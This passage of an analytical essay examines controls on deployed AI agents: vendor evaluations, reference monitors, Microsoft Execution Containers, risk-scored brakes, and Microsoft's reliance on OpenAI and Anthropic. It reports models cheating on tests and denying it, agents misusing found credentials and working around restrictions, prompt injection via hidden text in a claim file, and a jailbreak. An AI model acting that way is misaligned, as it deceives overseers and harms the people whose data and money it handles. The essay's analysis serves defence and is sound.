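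Even so, a gap of nearly 80 times between the best model and the worst is too large to be noise. A deployer with enough runs should expect some cheating even from the best model, which is a good reason to build the controls Nadella wants. But the gap came mainly from how the makers trained their models, not from anything deployers did, and Nadella's essay leaves that training aside. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." Deployers can also take a precaution by choosing a model with this in mind, which gives makers a commercial reason to do better.

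Choosing a model by its maker's name would be a mistake, because models from the same maker can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Rankings also change with the risk being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions like those in the insurer's claim file.

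### Checks by outsiders

Most public data on model safety comes from the makers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. Gray Swan offers an alternative, though it isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It keeps its test questions secret so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but deployers can't rerun the tests and must trust Gray Swan instead of the makers.

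In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when questioned. The denials should worry deployers at least as much as the cheating, because an insurer trying to explain an incident might begin by asking the assistant what it had done. The following month, news emerged that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions online in a UK safety evaluation. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes this as part of a growing problem of control.

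Government tests still assess the model, not the deployer's own set-up. The testers also choose which models and dangers to examine, and results on hacking may have little bearing on an office assistant. Makers hire outside testers as well, but Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or Meta, named those they used to assess risks.

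An independent audit goes further than a test because the auditor can check whether the company kept the commitments in its safety framework. To do this, the auditor needs access to internal records and staff who are willing to talk. METR and Redwood Research did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in. Some laws are beginning to require regular audits.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory, would be there beforehand and could see unreleased models and internal warnings that never reach a system card. An evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the agents' forbidden messages in May with the July outage, though OpenAI's own staff had the same chance and missed the connection.

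The value of such evaluators to the insurer would depend on what they were free to publish. A model maker would want them to keep its secrets, so customers might get the evaluators' conclusions without the evidence. Customers would then be trusting the evaluators instead of the model maker, which is an improvement only if the evaluators can report bad results without losing their access. Evaluators at a model maker would also learn nothing about how Microsoft's harness handles the insurer's files.

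Nadella indicated that he supported embedded evaluators, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI published on 14 September, less than four weeks before his essay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had started the slowdown debate by arguing that AI development should slow down or risk a loss of control. He and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had already suggested such evaluators.

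Nadella's support for embedded evaluators counts against reading the October essay as an attempt to relieve model makers of responsibility. If he wanted deployers to carry the whole burden, he would have little reason to want outsiders checking the makers' work at the source. His support could be self-interested, since Microsoft is a large customer that would gain from closer scrutiny of its suppliers, and support is easy to express. But Microsoft trains models too, so a general rule would presumably put evaluators in its own laboratories. It seems more likely that Nadella wants checks on both makers and deployers. However, none of the essay's seven principles mentions embedded evaluators, so someone who read only the essay would not know that he had backed them.

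## How controls outside the model work, including the brake

Deployers can use tests and evaluators to learn what to expect from a model, but these can't stop an agent that is already running. Nadella wants controls outside the model to do that, and they should work whether or not the model behaves well.

### One email, from request to record

Suppose the claims handler asks the office assistant to send a claimant the insurer's decision. The model replies with a proposal, a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as "send email", and gives the recipient, the message and any attachments.

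The harness reads the proposal and adds facts that the model cannot change, such as which agent made it, for which employee and on which claim. It then passes everything to a permission check, a separate program that compares the request with the insurer's rules. The rules might let the assistant write only to the address on the claim, forbid it to attach medical records, and require the handler's approval for any letter that promises money. The check allows the request, refuses it or holds it for approval.

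If the check allows the email, the mail system sends it with a key hidden from the model. Hiding the key matters because an agent that finds one can use it elsewhere, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents did with credentials they found.

The permission check and the mail system, not the model, write the record. They should log the request and the decision before the email goes out and the result afterwards, so that a crash in between still leaves a trace. Nadella wants this evidence to be tamper-proof, but engineers often settle for making tampering obvious. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later codes no longer match. Engineers also keep a copy where the agent's account cannot write.

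The result or refusal then goes back to the model, which proposes its next step. Anthropic found that its models tended to work around restrictions, so repeated refusals in one task are a good reason to alert somebody.

This arrangement would stop the attack in which hidden text tells the assistant to forward medical records to an outside address. The check would refuse because the address is not the claimant's, even if the text had fooled the model. But if the hidden text told the assistant to reject a valid claim, the rejection letter would pass every rule, because it would go to the claimant with no attachment and no promise of money. Permission checks can control where information goes and which systems an agent changes, but they can't determine whether a permitted letter is correct.

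### The rule from the 1970s

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, but worried that one user's program might read another's secrets. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the Air Force, proposed a "reference monitor" to check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against its user's permissions. Anderson set three conditions for the checking mechanism: programs must be unable to tamper with it, it must run on every attempt, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

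Nadella's one sentence on the 1970s covers the first two conditions but leaves out the third. That one may be the hardest to meet today, because the controls around a company's agents can involve the operating system, the mail system, an identity service and several cloud products, and nobody can test all of that completely. A control outside the model is protected from the model's mistakes, but it can still fail because of a programmer's mistake, as happened when a bug in code of this kind let Copilot summarise confidential emails.

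Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles, several of which apply directly to agents. Complete mediation, which Anderson also demanded, means that every access is checked. Least privilege means that each program has only the permissions its job requires. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses anything that no rule allows. For example, an insurer might list the addresses its assistant may write to. If it forgets one, a letter is late, whereas forgetting an address on a list of forbidden ones could cause a leak. Separation of privilege requires two keys for one lock, like a payment that needs two signatures. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection to be easy to use, because otherwise people apply it wrongly.

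These ideas work best for requests with a clear answer, such as whether a program may read a particular file. A list of permissions cannot settle whether a letter treats a claimant fairly, because that requires judgement. A deployer could ask a second model to judge the letter, but models that monitor other models have shown weaknesses of their own.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's version of this approach for Windows is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A container is a closed-off space in which a program can reach only what a policy allows. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), which introduced an early preview of MXC in June, argues for containers on the grounds that agents often write new code for each request, so their behaviour is hard to predict. A container lets them do useful work without the logged-in user's full authority.

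Microsoft released MXC for general use on 7 October 2026, three days before Nadella's essay. The announcement on the Windows Developer Blog, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, states the principle that "An agent cannot be its own security authority." Its example is a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's files, and it may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs. It might decide to change those settings to finish faster, which could break the site. Under MXC, the developer gives the agent permission to read the settings but not to change them, and Windows should then block any attempt by the model or its code to change them.

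Even with MXC, the agent in this example could break the site by writing bad code, because it has permission to change the website's files. Someone still has to test the new version before it goes live.

Developers can put a single tool, the harness or the entire agent inside a container. An MXC policy covers files, network connections and the user interface. Interface permissions matter because an agent that can click and type in other programs may be able to use those programs to do what it can't do directly.

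MXC also has enforcement, learning and permissive modes. In security software generally, enforcement mode blocks whatever the policy forbids, learning mode records what a program uses so that someone can write a policy from the results, and permissive mode logs violations but allows them. Learning and permissive modes are useful for setting up an agent without constantly interrupting it, but a policy based on a week of observation may allow everything the agent did that week, including things it should not have done. A company that never switches to enforcement could also truthfully say after an accident that it had a containment policy, even though the policy had blocked nothing.

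It is less clear how much control the deployer has. On 7 October Microsoft said that connections to two of its products were still to come. The connection to Entra, its identity service, would help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, and the one to Agent 365, its product for managing agents, would let IT departments apply policies and monitor what agents do. On 17 November Microsoft (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Intune at Microsoft Ignite*, said it was "rolling out" MXC policies in Intune, which companies use to manage their computers. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) shows that, for each folder, an administrator can deny access, allow reading only, or allow reading and writing, and can apply the policy to every known agent that supports MXC or only to some of them. But three days after Microsoft's announcement, Nair still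 described these policies as in private preview, so only selected customers could use them. For most other customers, an agent's limits were presumably still largely those its developer had chosen.

The policies also apply only to agents that support MXC. Microsoft has a separate tool, in public preview, that flags as noncompliant any computer running an agent the company has banned, and can then cut the whole computer off from company data. MXC is for agents running on Windows machines, so if the insurer's assistant runs in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft has to provide similar limits there.

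### Microsoft's version of the brake

MXC sets limits on an agent before it starts, while Nadella's emergency brake is meant to stop a task already under way. Microsoft announced something close to that brake on 19 October, nine days after the essay. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes a risk score for each agent, which Microsoft's software continuously updates using signals from the company's identity, network, cloud and device-security products. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended. As it rises, the system may first restrict the agent to read-only access, and may then require a person's approval for high-impact actions. At the top of the scale, the system isolates the software running the agent or stops it.

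These restrictions can take effect during a task, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026), because an agent that started on a legitimate job may meet untrusted material halfway through. A graduated response is more practical than an all-or-nothing switch because staff may hesitate if their only option is to shut everything down, whereas making an agent read-only for ten minutes causes little disruption. But a read-only agent that an attacker controls could still collect medical records, and could leak them if it had any way to send information out.

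Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any time, while the new controls Riley describes restrict agents as their risk scores rise. If a claims handler saw an assistant writing nonsense to a claimant while its score was still low, the insurer would need another way to stop it. It could take away the agent's access, which Microsoft (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365*, says organisations can do for agents with their own Entra identity. Microsoft planned to finish extending those identities in December to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's cloud and several other suppliers. The risk score reached preview on 17 November.

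Another part of the release has AI agents watching other AI agents, which is close to the arrangement Nadella warned about in the essay. When an agent's score changes, Microsoft's "Guardian Agents" can investigate and then either recommend containment or impose it. People still control the policy and the approval rules, Riley reports, and the monitoring sits outside the MXC container, so a compromised agent inside cannot switch it off. The arrangement is easier to defend if the Guardian Agents can only tighten limits, because a mistaken stop wastes time, but a mistaken decision to loosen limits could let an attack continue.

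### Who stops the agent, and what stops

Nadella does not specify exactly how the brake would work or who counts as an authorised person. In the insurer's case, the claims handler is likely to notice a strange letter first, while the security team is more likely to notice strange network traffic. Letting both of them pause the assistant makes sense because an unnecessary pause usually does little harm. Restarting it should be harder, and should wait until someone has gathered what every team knows about the agent. Such a rule might have kept OpenAI from resuming its hacking tests too early in July. The agent should never be able to restart itself, but it should be able to stop itself, which one of Anthropic's models apparently could not do in January.

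The person with the brake also needs to know when to use it, and during Anthropic's break-ins nobody was watching closely enough to know. Useful warning signs include repeated refusals, a sudden rise in the number of actions and contact with an unfamiliar address. False alarms make these signs harder to use. Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 tasks a day, one of which goes badly wrong, and an alarm catches 95% of bad tasks but also goes off for 2% of good ones. Staff will get about 20 false alarms a day and roughly one real one, so they may stop looking carefully. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever serious failures are rare and the alarm is imperfect.

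Stopping "the model" can also mean several things. The harness can stop sending it requests, which prevents new proposals but does not end a program that the agent has already started. Shutting down the container ends the programs inside it but leaves emails waiting on the mail server and jobs scheduled on other machines. Revoking the agent's identity should cut it off from other systems, although some credentials keep working until they expire. If the agent has started other agents, somebody has to find and stop those too. Some effects would remain even after all of these measures. For example, shutting down Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had already published on PyPI.

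Stopping an agent should also leave the employee able to work. If the agent uses the employee's account, blocking that account stops both. Microsoft says that separate identities let security teams restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps their access. That should make people more willing to use the brake when work is busy.

Half-finished work can be dangerous. If someone stops the assistant after it has paid a claim but before it has marked the claim as paid, another assistant that picks up the file may pay again. Databases handle this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail, but a transaction in the insurer's database can't reverse a bank transfer or an email. The application builder can give each payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects a second request with the same number, and can mark safe stopping points between steps. A pause would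 then finish or undo the current step before stopping, while an emergency shutdown would stop at once and leave a list of what needs repair.

### How much happens before the agent stops

Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds, its supervisor needs four minutes to notice a problem, and stopping the agent takes another minute. In those five minutes, or 300 seconds, the agent takes 300 ÷ 2 = 150 actions. The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions.

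| Situation | Time to notice | Time to stop | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action every two seconds | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 150 |
| The same, but stopping is twice as fast | 4 minutes | 30 seconds | 135 |
| The same, but noticing is twice as fast | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 90 |
| Ten copies of the agent at once | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 1,500 |
| A person who takes one action a minute | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |

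In this example, the agent takes 120 of its 150 actions before anyone notices a problem. Detecting the problem sooner would therefore help far more than stopping the agent faster, since even an instant stop would prevent only the last 30 actions.

Most of those actions may be harmless or easy to reverse, such as opening a file or saving a draft, but the brake comes too late for the others. If one action in 50 is irreversible, such as sending money or deleting a record that has no backup, 150 actions include three of them on average. Only a check before the action can prevent those, so approval is needed as well as the brake.

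Requiring human approval for every action would not work. An agent that proposes an action every two seconds proposes 1,800 an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, an hour of the agent's work takes 15 hours to approve. If 36 of those actions are irreversible, reviewing only those takes 18 minutes. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the same trade-off in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Human review makes the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent credentials preserve its autonomy at greater risk. Microsoft compromised by putting the controls in the software around the model, which can block most bad actions without waiting for a person.

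Approvers can only judge what they are shown, so the screen should display the actual recipient, amount and attachment from the request. A summary by the model could be wrong in the same way as the action. Approvers also get tired, and someone who has clicked "yes" 200 times that day is unlikely to read the next request closely, so the system should keep the number of requests low.

Some irreversible actions can be delayed to leave time to cancel them. If the mail system holds each of the assistant's letters for ten minutes, a supervisor who takes five minutes to notice and stop a problem can still cancel all of them. The delay would matter little to a claimant who has waited weeks for a decision. The mail system could also limit the assistant to five letters a minute, so that at most 25 go out during those five minutes, however fast the model works. The insurer could set either rule without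 knowing anything about the model's weights, if its mail system or Microsoft's harness offers the option.

### How far an agent resembles an insider

Microsoft's security business has adopted Nadella's comparison. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, used it to present the October controls, and Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft Security, wrote of the "agentic insider". The phrase is also good marketing, since companies that already buy Microsoft's tools for managing staff could buy more of them for their agents. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reports that the new features are part of Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, and Project Perception, Microsoft's AI security system.

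Identity controls used for people also work well for agents. A company needs to know whether a user or their agent opened a file, which is hard when both use the same account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that runs in the user's session, but the programs it starts can be tagged to show that the agent started them. In Nair's example of what can go wrong without separate checks on agents, a company blocks an employee's access to email because their computer fails a security test, but the employee gets around the block by asking an AI agent to fetch something from the inbox.

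The first step is to find the agents. Riley reports that Microsoft's tools can now recognise 60 types of agent on employees' machines, including Claude Code and Codex. According to EconoTimes, the tools detect agents by their activity, so an agent that someone has installed but never used may not show up. Microsoft says organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May 2026. Few companies have had to track so many new users of their internal systems so quickly, and many may lack the staff to do it.

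Least privilege also applies to agents, but it has to be stricter. Under Microsoft's October plan, an agent gets only the permissions it needs for a task, only while the task lasts, and never more than the employee it works for. That last limit is weaker than it sounds because an agent works much faster than a person. A claims handler may be able to open every file in the department but look at only a few a day, having no time or reason to open the rest. An agent with the same permissions could read all of them in an afternoon. Many companies have given staff more access than they need and have relied, perhaps without noticing, on people being slow. Limiting an agent to the one claim it is handling solves this problem, which mostly remains if the agent is limited only by the handler's permissions.

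Some controls work better on agents than on people. Software can record every action an agent takes, and a company can run the same task again in a test environment, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. It can also try to trick the agent with hundreds of invented files, or pause it overnight. Employees' privacy and legal rights rule out doing much of this to them. Any argument that agents are harder to control than people should account for these advantages.

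The comparison is weakest where a company uses many copies of one model. If a criminal bribes one claims handler, the others are probably still honest, but hidden text in a claim file that fools one copy of an assistant is likely to fool the rest. Companies often guard against dishonest staff by having a second person approve a payment, but this achieves much less if one copy of a model requests the payment and another copy approves it. Nadella's principle of model diversity addresses the problem, though different models can share a weakness, as the widespread cheating in Kouremetis's tests suggests.

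Personal sanctions don't carry over to models at all. An employee who steals data may lose their job, face a lawsuit or go to prison, and fear of this keeps some people honest. A company can stop using a model, but it cannot fine or sue the model. Warnings can still affect what a model does, but in Kouremetis's tests they backfired with some models, so a company should test the wording and not rely on warnings as a deterrent. Penalties can deter only the people and companies around the model, including the maker that trained it, the builder that wrote its harness and the deployer that gave it the job.

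## Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

Nadella's advice also applies to Microsoft, whose Copilot assistants use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By his argument, Microsoft remains responsible for what those models do in its products. How well it can meet that responsibility depends on what it can find out about a model, whether it can refuse it, and how fast it could replace it. These factors differ between the two suppliers because Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's technology but gets Claude as a service that depends on Anthropic.

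### What Microsoft owns of OpenAI

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by April 2026, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without the funding rounds shortly before the reorganisation. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* gave the same 27% figure six months later. New investors may have diluted the stake since then.

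The companies changed their commercial terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published nearly identical summaries:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.
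- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but only up to a total cap. Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI.

On 27 February, the day OpenAI announced new investors, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft that nothing in their relationship had changed, including the exclusive licence. The exclusivity ended abruptly exactly two months later, on 27 April. During those two months, both companies had to deal with an awkward agreement under which Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing agents.

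Money also flows from OpenAI to Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Foley reports that OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. OpenAI is therefore a supplier to Microsoft, an investment and a major customer. Microsoft could replace OpenAI's model in an office assistant far more easily than it could replace OpenAI's cloud orders.

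### What Microsoft can see inside OpenAI's models

The October 2025 terms gave Microsoft rights to the architecture, the weights, the code that runs the models and the code for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). If Microsoft holds copies, it can, unlike the insurer, search the weights for traces of a behaviour and retrain a model to see whether a hidden ability comes out. The April summaries mention only "models and products", but these rights have probably survived, because a licence to a model would be worth little without the weights.

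Even so, Microsoft would face the opacity that Nadella describes at the start of his essay. The October list also leaves out training data, so Microsoft may be no more able than the insurer to check whether a model had been trained on the test questions.

An unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. In October, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, including models meant only for internal use. Those rights were to last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that matches people at most tasks. The April summaries don't mention research, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has these rights. Even if it does, the published terms don't require OpenAI to tell Microsoft about a warning sign like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May.

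### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft described a closer arrangement with OpenAI to the British government in October 2023, shortly before an international summit on AI safety. In the account, quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft said the two companies had together set capability thresholds, levels of ability that triggered a review. When a model reached a threshold, a joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed it before its first release or use in a product.

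The board worked from documents in which the companies described how each had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including by trying to make it misbehave and, where appropriate, having outsiders test it. Microsoft then did its own review of the model inside the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked.

The insurer needs both reviews. The joint review could catch a model that was too dangerous for anyone to release, while Microsoft's own could catch a harness that let an otherwise acceptable model email medical records to strangers. Microsoft did not explain in its account what happened if the two companies disagreed. Either company may have been able to block a release, or the board may only have given advice, in which case OpenAI could have gone ahead.

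It is also unclear whether the board still exists. Neither the October 2025 terms nor the April 2026 summaries mention it. The word "safety" appears once in the October terms, as a condition on Microsoft's use of the most advanced future models, and not at all in the April summaries. The omission is weak evidence that the board is gone, since a confidential safety arrangement could easily continue without appearing in a business announcement. But customers shouldn't count the 2023 board among the safeguards on the models they buy now.

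A review board can also examine only the models sent to it. In testimony played at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, former OpenAI executive Mira Murati was asked whether Altman had told the truth when he said OpenAI's lawyers had found that a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board. She answered no.

A joint board would be harder to run now than in 2023. Amazon and Google can now sell OpenAI's models too, and they would be unlikely to welcome a rival having a say in when those models are released. Competition regulators might also object. Warren reported in *Microsoft and Apple ditch OpenAI board seats amid regulatory scrutiny* that Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board less than eight months after getting it, and that OpenAI would hold meetings with its closest partners instead. Regulators had reason to worry about one company having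 so much influence, but an observer might have learned of safety problems early.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the business, is supposed to have the power to stop a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a model. Microsoft has no known role in the committee.

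Microsoft can surely keep an OpenAI model out of its own products, but that refusal would have less effect than it used to. Until April, Azure was the only cloud for OpenAI's standard programming interface, even when a customer bought access from OpenAI directly. Today a model that Microsoft turned down could go on sale at Amazon the same week. The exception to shipping first on Azure concerns what Microsoft can support technically, and it is unclear from the April terms whether OpenAI would have to wait if Microsoft declined a model because it seemed unsafe.

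The licence should let Microsoft keep running its existing OpenAI models until 2032, even if relations between the companies worsen. Microsoft can also move work to Claude, open-weight models or its own MAI models. Directions on Microsoft, the analyst firm where Foley works, sees the new terms as part of a general move away from relying on single suppliers. One of its analysts, David Berry, told Foley that Microsoft "is reducing its exposure to OpenAI", though the order backlog shows how much exposure remains.

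### A smaller stake in Anthropic

Microsoft's agreement with Anthropic is newer and much more limited. Anthropic (2025) announced it with Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA on 18 November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity and made an option-like commitment to contract for up to one gigawatt more. In return, according to Microsoft, NVIDIA would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Microsoft also promised to keep offering Claude across its Copilot products. *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic reveal major AI partnerships* (Chambers) describes the three companies as customers of each other.

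Anthropic's purchases are thus worth at least six times as much as Microsoft's investment. The announcement doesn't give a percentage for Microsoft's stake. It also doesn't mention a licence to Claude's weights, a right to inspect them or a joint safety board. Microsoft may have some of these, but neither company has said so publicly. Microsoft can test Claude thoroughly from the outside, and it is a large enough customer that it can probably get answers the insurer can't, but it seems to know much less about Claude's internals than about GPT's.

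Microsoft nevertheless uses Claude for some of the most sensitive work in its products. It lists Claude as an option for editing in Excel and as the model behind Copilot Cowork. Cowork carries out tasks across a customer's email, meetings, documents and stored files, and an agent with that much access is what Nadella means by an insider.

### Who runs Claude and who handles the data

An insurer might send a claim file to Claude through any of several Microsoft products, and the product it used would determine which company was responsible for handling the data.

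| Way of using Claude | Anthropic's role | Who is responsible for handling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, ordinary Claude models | Subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles data on Microsoft's instructions | Microsoft, under its own data protection terms |
| Microsoft's online services, preview models that retain data | Independent processor | Anthropic, under its own terms |
| Microsoft Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Runs the model on Azure's machines | Anthropic |

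The first arrangement began on 7 January 2026. Until then, according to Topedia's *Reminder* (2026), an administrator who wanted Claude in Copilot had to opt in to Anthropic's own commercial terms. Since then, Anthropic has worked under Microsoft's direction and contract, so for ordinary Copilot use Microsoft took on a responsibility that Anthropic previously held. *Anthropic Models in Microsoft Online Services*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, describes the exception for preview models that retain data, which stay off unless an administrator turns them on.

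Foundry is Microsoft's service for companies that want to build their own AI applications. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes two hosting options for Claude there. In one, Claude runs on Azure, at first only as Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. In the other, Anthropic hosts it, and customers get more features and a wider choice of models. Even on Azure, Microsoft names Anthropic as the company that operates the model, processes the data and provides the service-level agreement, a promise about how reliably the service will run. Microsoft supplies the machines, the login system, billing and tools that can block a response before it reaches a user.

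In the office-assistant example, one cloud company ran the model and could stop it. On Foundry, the host's role is split, because Microsoft has the machines and Anthropic operates what runs on them. A customer that wants a model paused quickly would do best to cut off its own application's access, which needs neither company's help.

Microsoft's default settings for Claude can also be confusing. Claude is off by default for customers in the UK and in the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within Europe. That commitment doesn't cover Claude. But a separate setting controls Claude inside Office apps such as Excel and PowerPoint. According to Microsoft, this setting is on by default for British and European accounts created after 25 March 2026, and customers with older accounts have to look up their default in a message centre. A British insurer could therefore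 find Claude off in one part of Copilot and on in another without having chosen either. The insurer can change both settings, but under Nadella's principle of independent controls the organisation should make the decision, and Microsoft has in effect made it if nobody there has noticed the default.

### When a maker's safeguard needs the customer's data

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, brought a sharper conflict. Anthropic would supply the model only if it could keep customers' requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offered the model in its coding assistant, Copilot, from 9 June. GitHub (2026) explained that Anthropic needed the data for its safety classifiers, which are programs that look for harmful use. Anthropic would not train on the data. No data was kept for the other Claude models in Copilot. For business customers,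 Fable 5 stayed off until their administrator accepted the new terms.

Both sides had a good safety reason for their position. An attacker may spread a harmful job over many innocent-looking requests, and a maker that deletes each request immediately is unlikely to see the pattern. But a company that sends its source code or medical files to a supplier creates another place from which they could leak. The maker's duty to prevent misuse therefore conflicts with the deployer's duty to prevent leaks, because each one's precautions increase the other's risk.

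Anthropic later relaxed its retention policy somewhat. Fable 5.1 also retains data by default, but GitHub (2026) announced in September that certain business customers could use it with no retention. Those customers presumably take on more of the monitoring for misuse, since Anthropic will have less data to review.

### The June 2026 cutoff

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 was added to GitHub Copilot, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules. It had to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to shut off both models for everyone to comply. GitHub removed Fable 5 from Copilot the same day.

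The government's letter did not describe the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, someone had used the technique to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It obeyed the order but argued that a weakness this narrow did not justify recalling a product. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic, so the company's account is not enough to judge whether the order was wise.

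By 27 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for a group of trusted cyber defenders (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), so most customers had been without Fable 5 for at least 19 days. It came back gradually, with a new classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

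GitHub Copilot users could switch to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, which were already in the menu and kept working. On 29 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Microsoft launched Claude on Azure. Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) called the contrast "hard to miss" and described the episode as a sign of how fragile access to the best models can be.

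Nadella drew a similar lesson in his June essay, where he called the ability to replace a main model a key test of a company's control and sovereignty. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* notes that the essay came only days after the cutoff. The October principle of model diversity is a shorter version of the same advice.

The cutoff supports that advice, but it was an easy test. Few businesses could have come to depend on a model within three days of its release. The order also covered only two models, so customers could use another Claude model instead. An order against the whole company would have cut off every Claude model at once. Such an order was plausible. Virtualization Review reports that in February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, though Anthropic said this would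 affect only work on the department's contracts.

A business that wants protection from such an order needs models from more than one maker. If it is outside the United States, it may also need a non-American maker, because the US government could restrict foreigners' access to OpenAI's models in the same way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Buying two models through Microsoft would not protect a business from a problem with Microsoft itself. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would remove most of these dependencies, but the business would have to manage the model and its safeguards alone.

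Two models may also be too few, because the other half of Nadella's principle is that no model should check its own work. Suppose the insurer uses Claude to write its decision letters and GPT to check them. If the insurer loses access to Claude, GPT can write the letters, but then either GPT checks its own work or the letters go unchecked. To follow both halves of the principle during a cutoff, the insurer needs a third model or enough staff to read the letters for a few weeks.

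The insurer could select another model in seconds, but finding out whether it is safe for the job would take longer because the old model's test results don't carry over. The insurer would have to repeat its tests on the new model, using invented claims, and might also need to change the standing instructions. A deployer can do this work in advance by testing a reserve model every month and sending it a small share of real tasks. Otherwise, when it had to switch, it would have to choose between stopping work and using an untested model.

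Ordinary retirements allow more time. On 31 July GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that it would drop six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It suggested replacing each Claude model with a newer Claude, and the Gemini model with a newer Gemini. Moving to a newer model from the same maker is the easiest change for a customer, but a business that always follows such advice will stay with the makers it started with.

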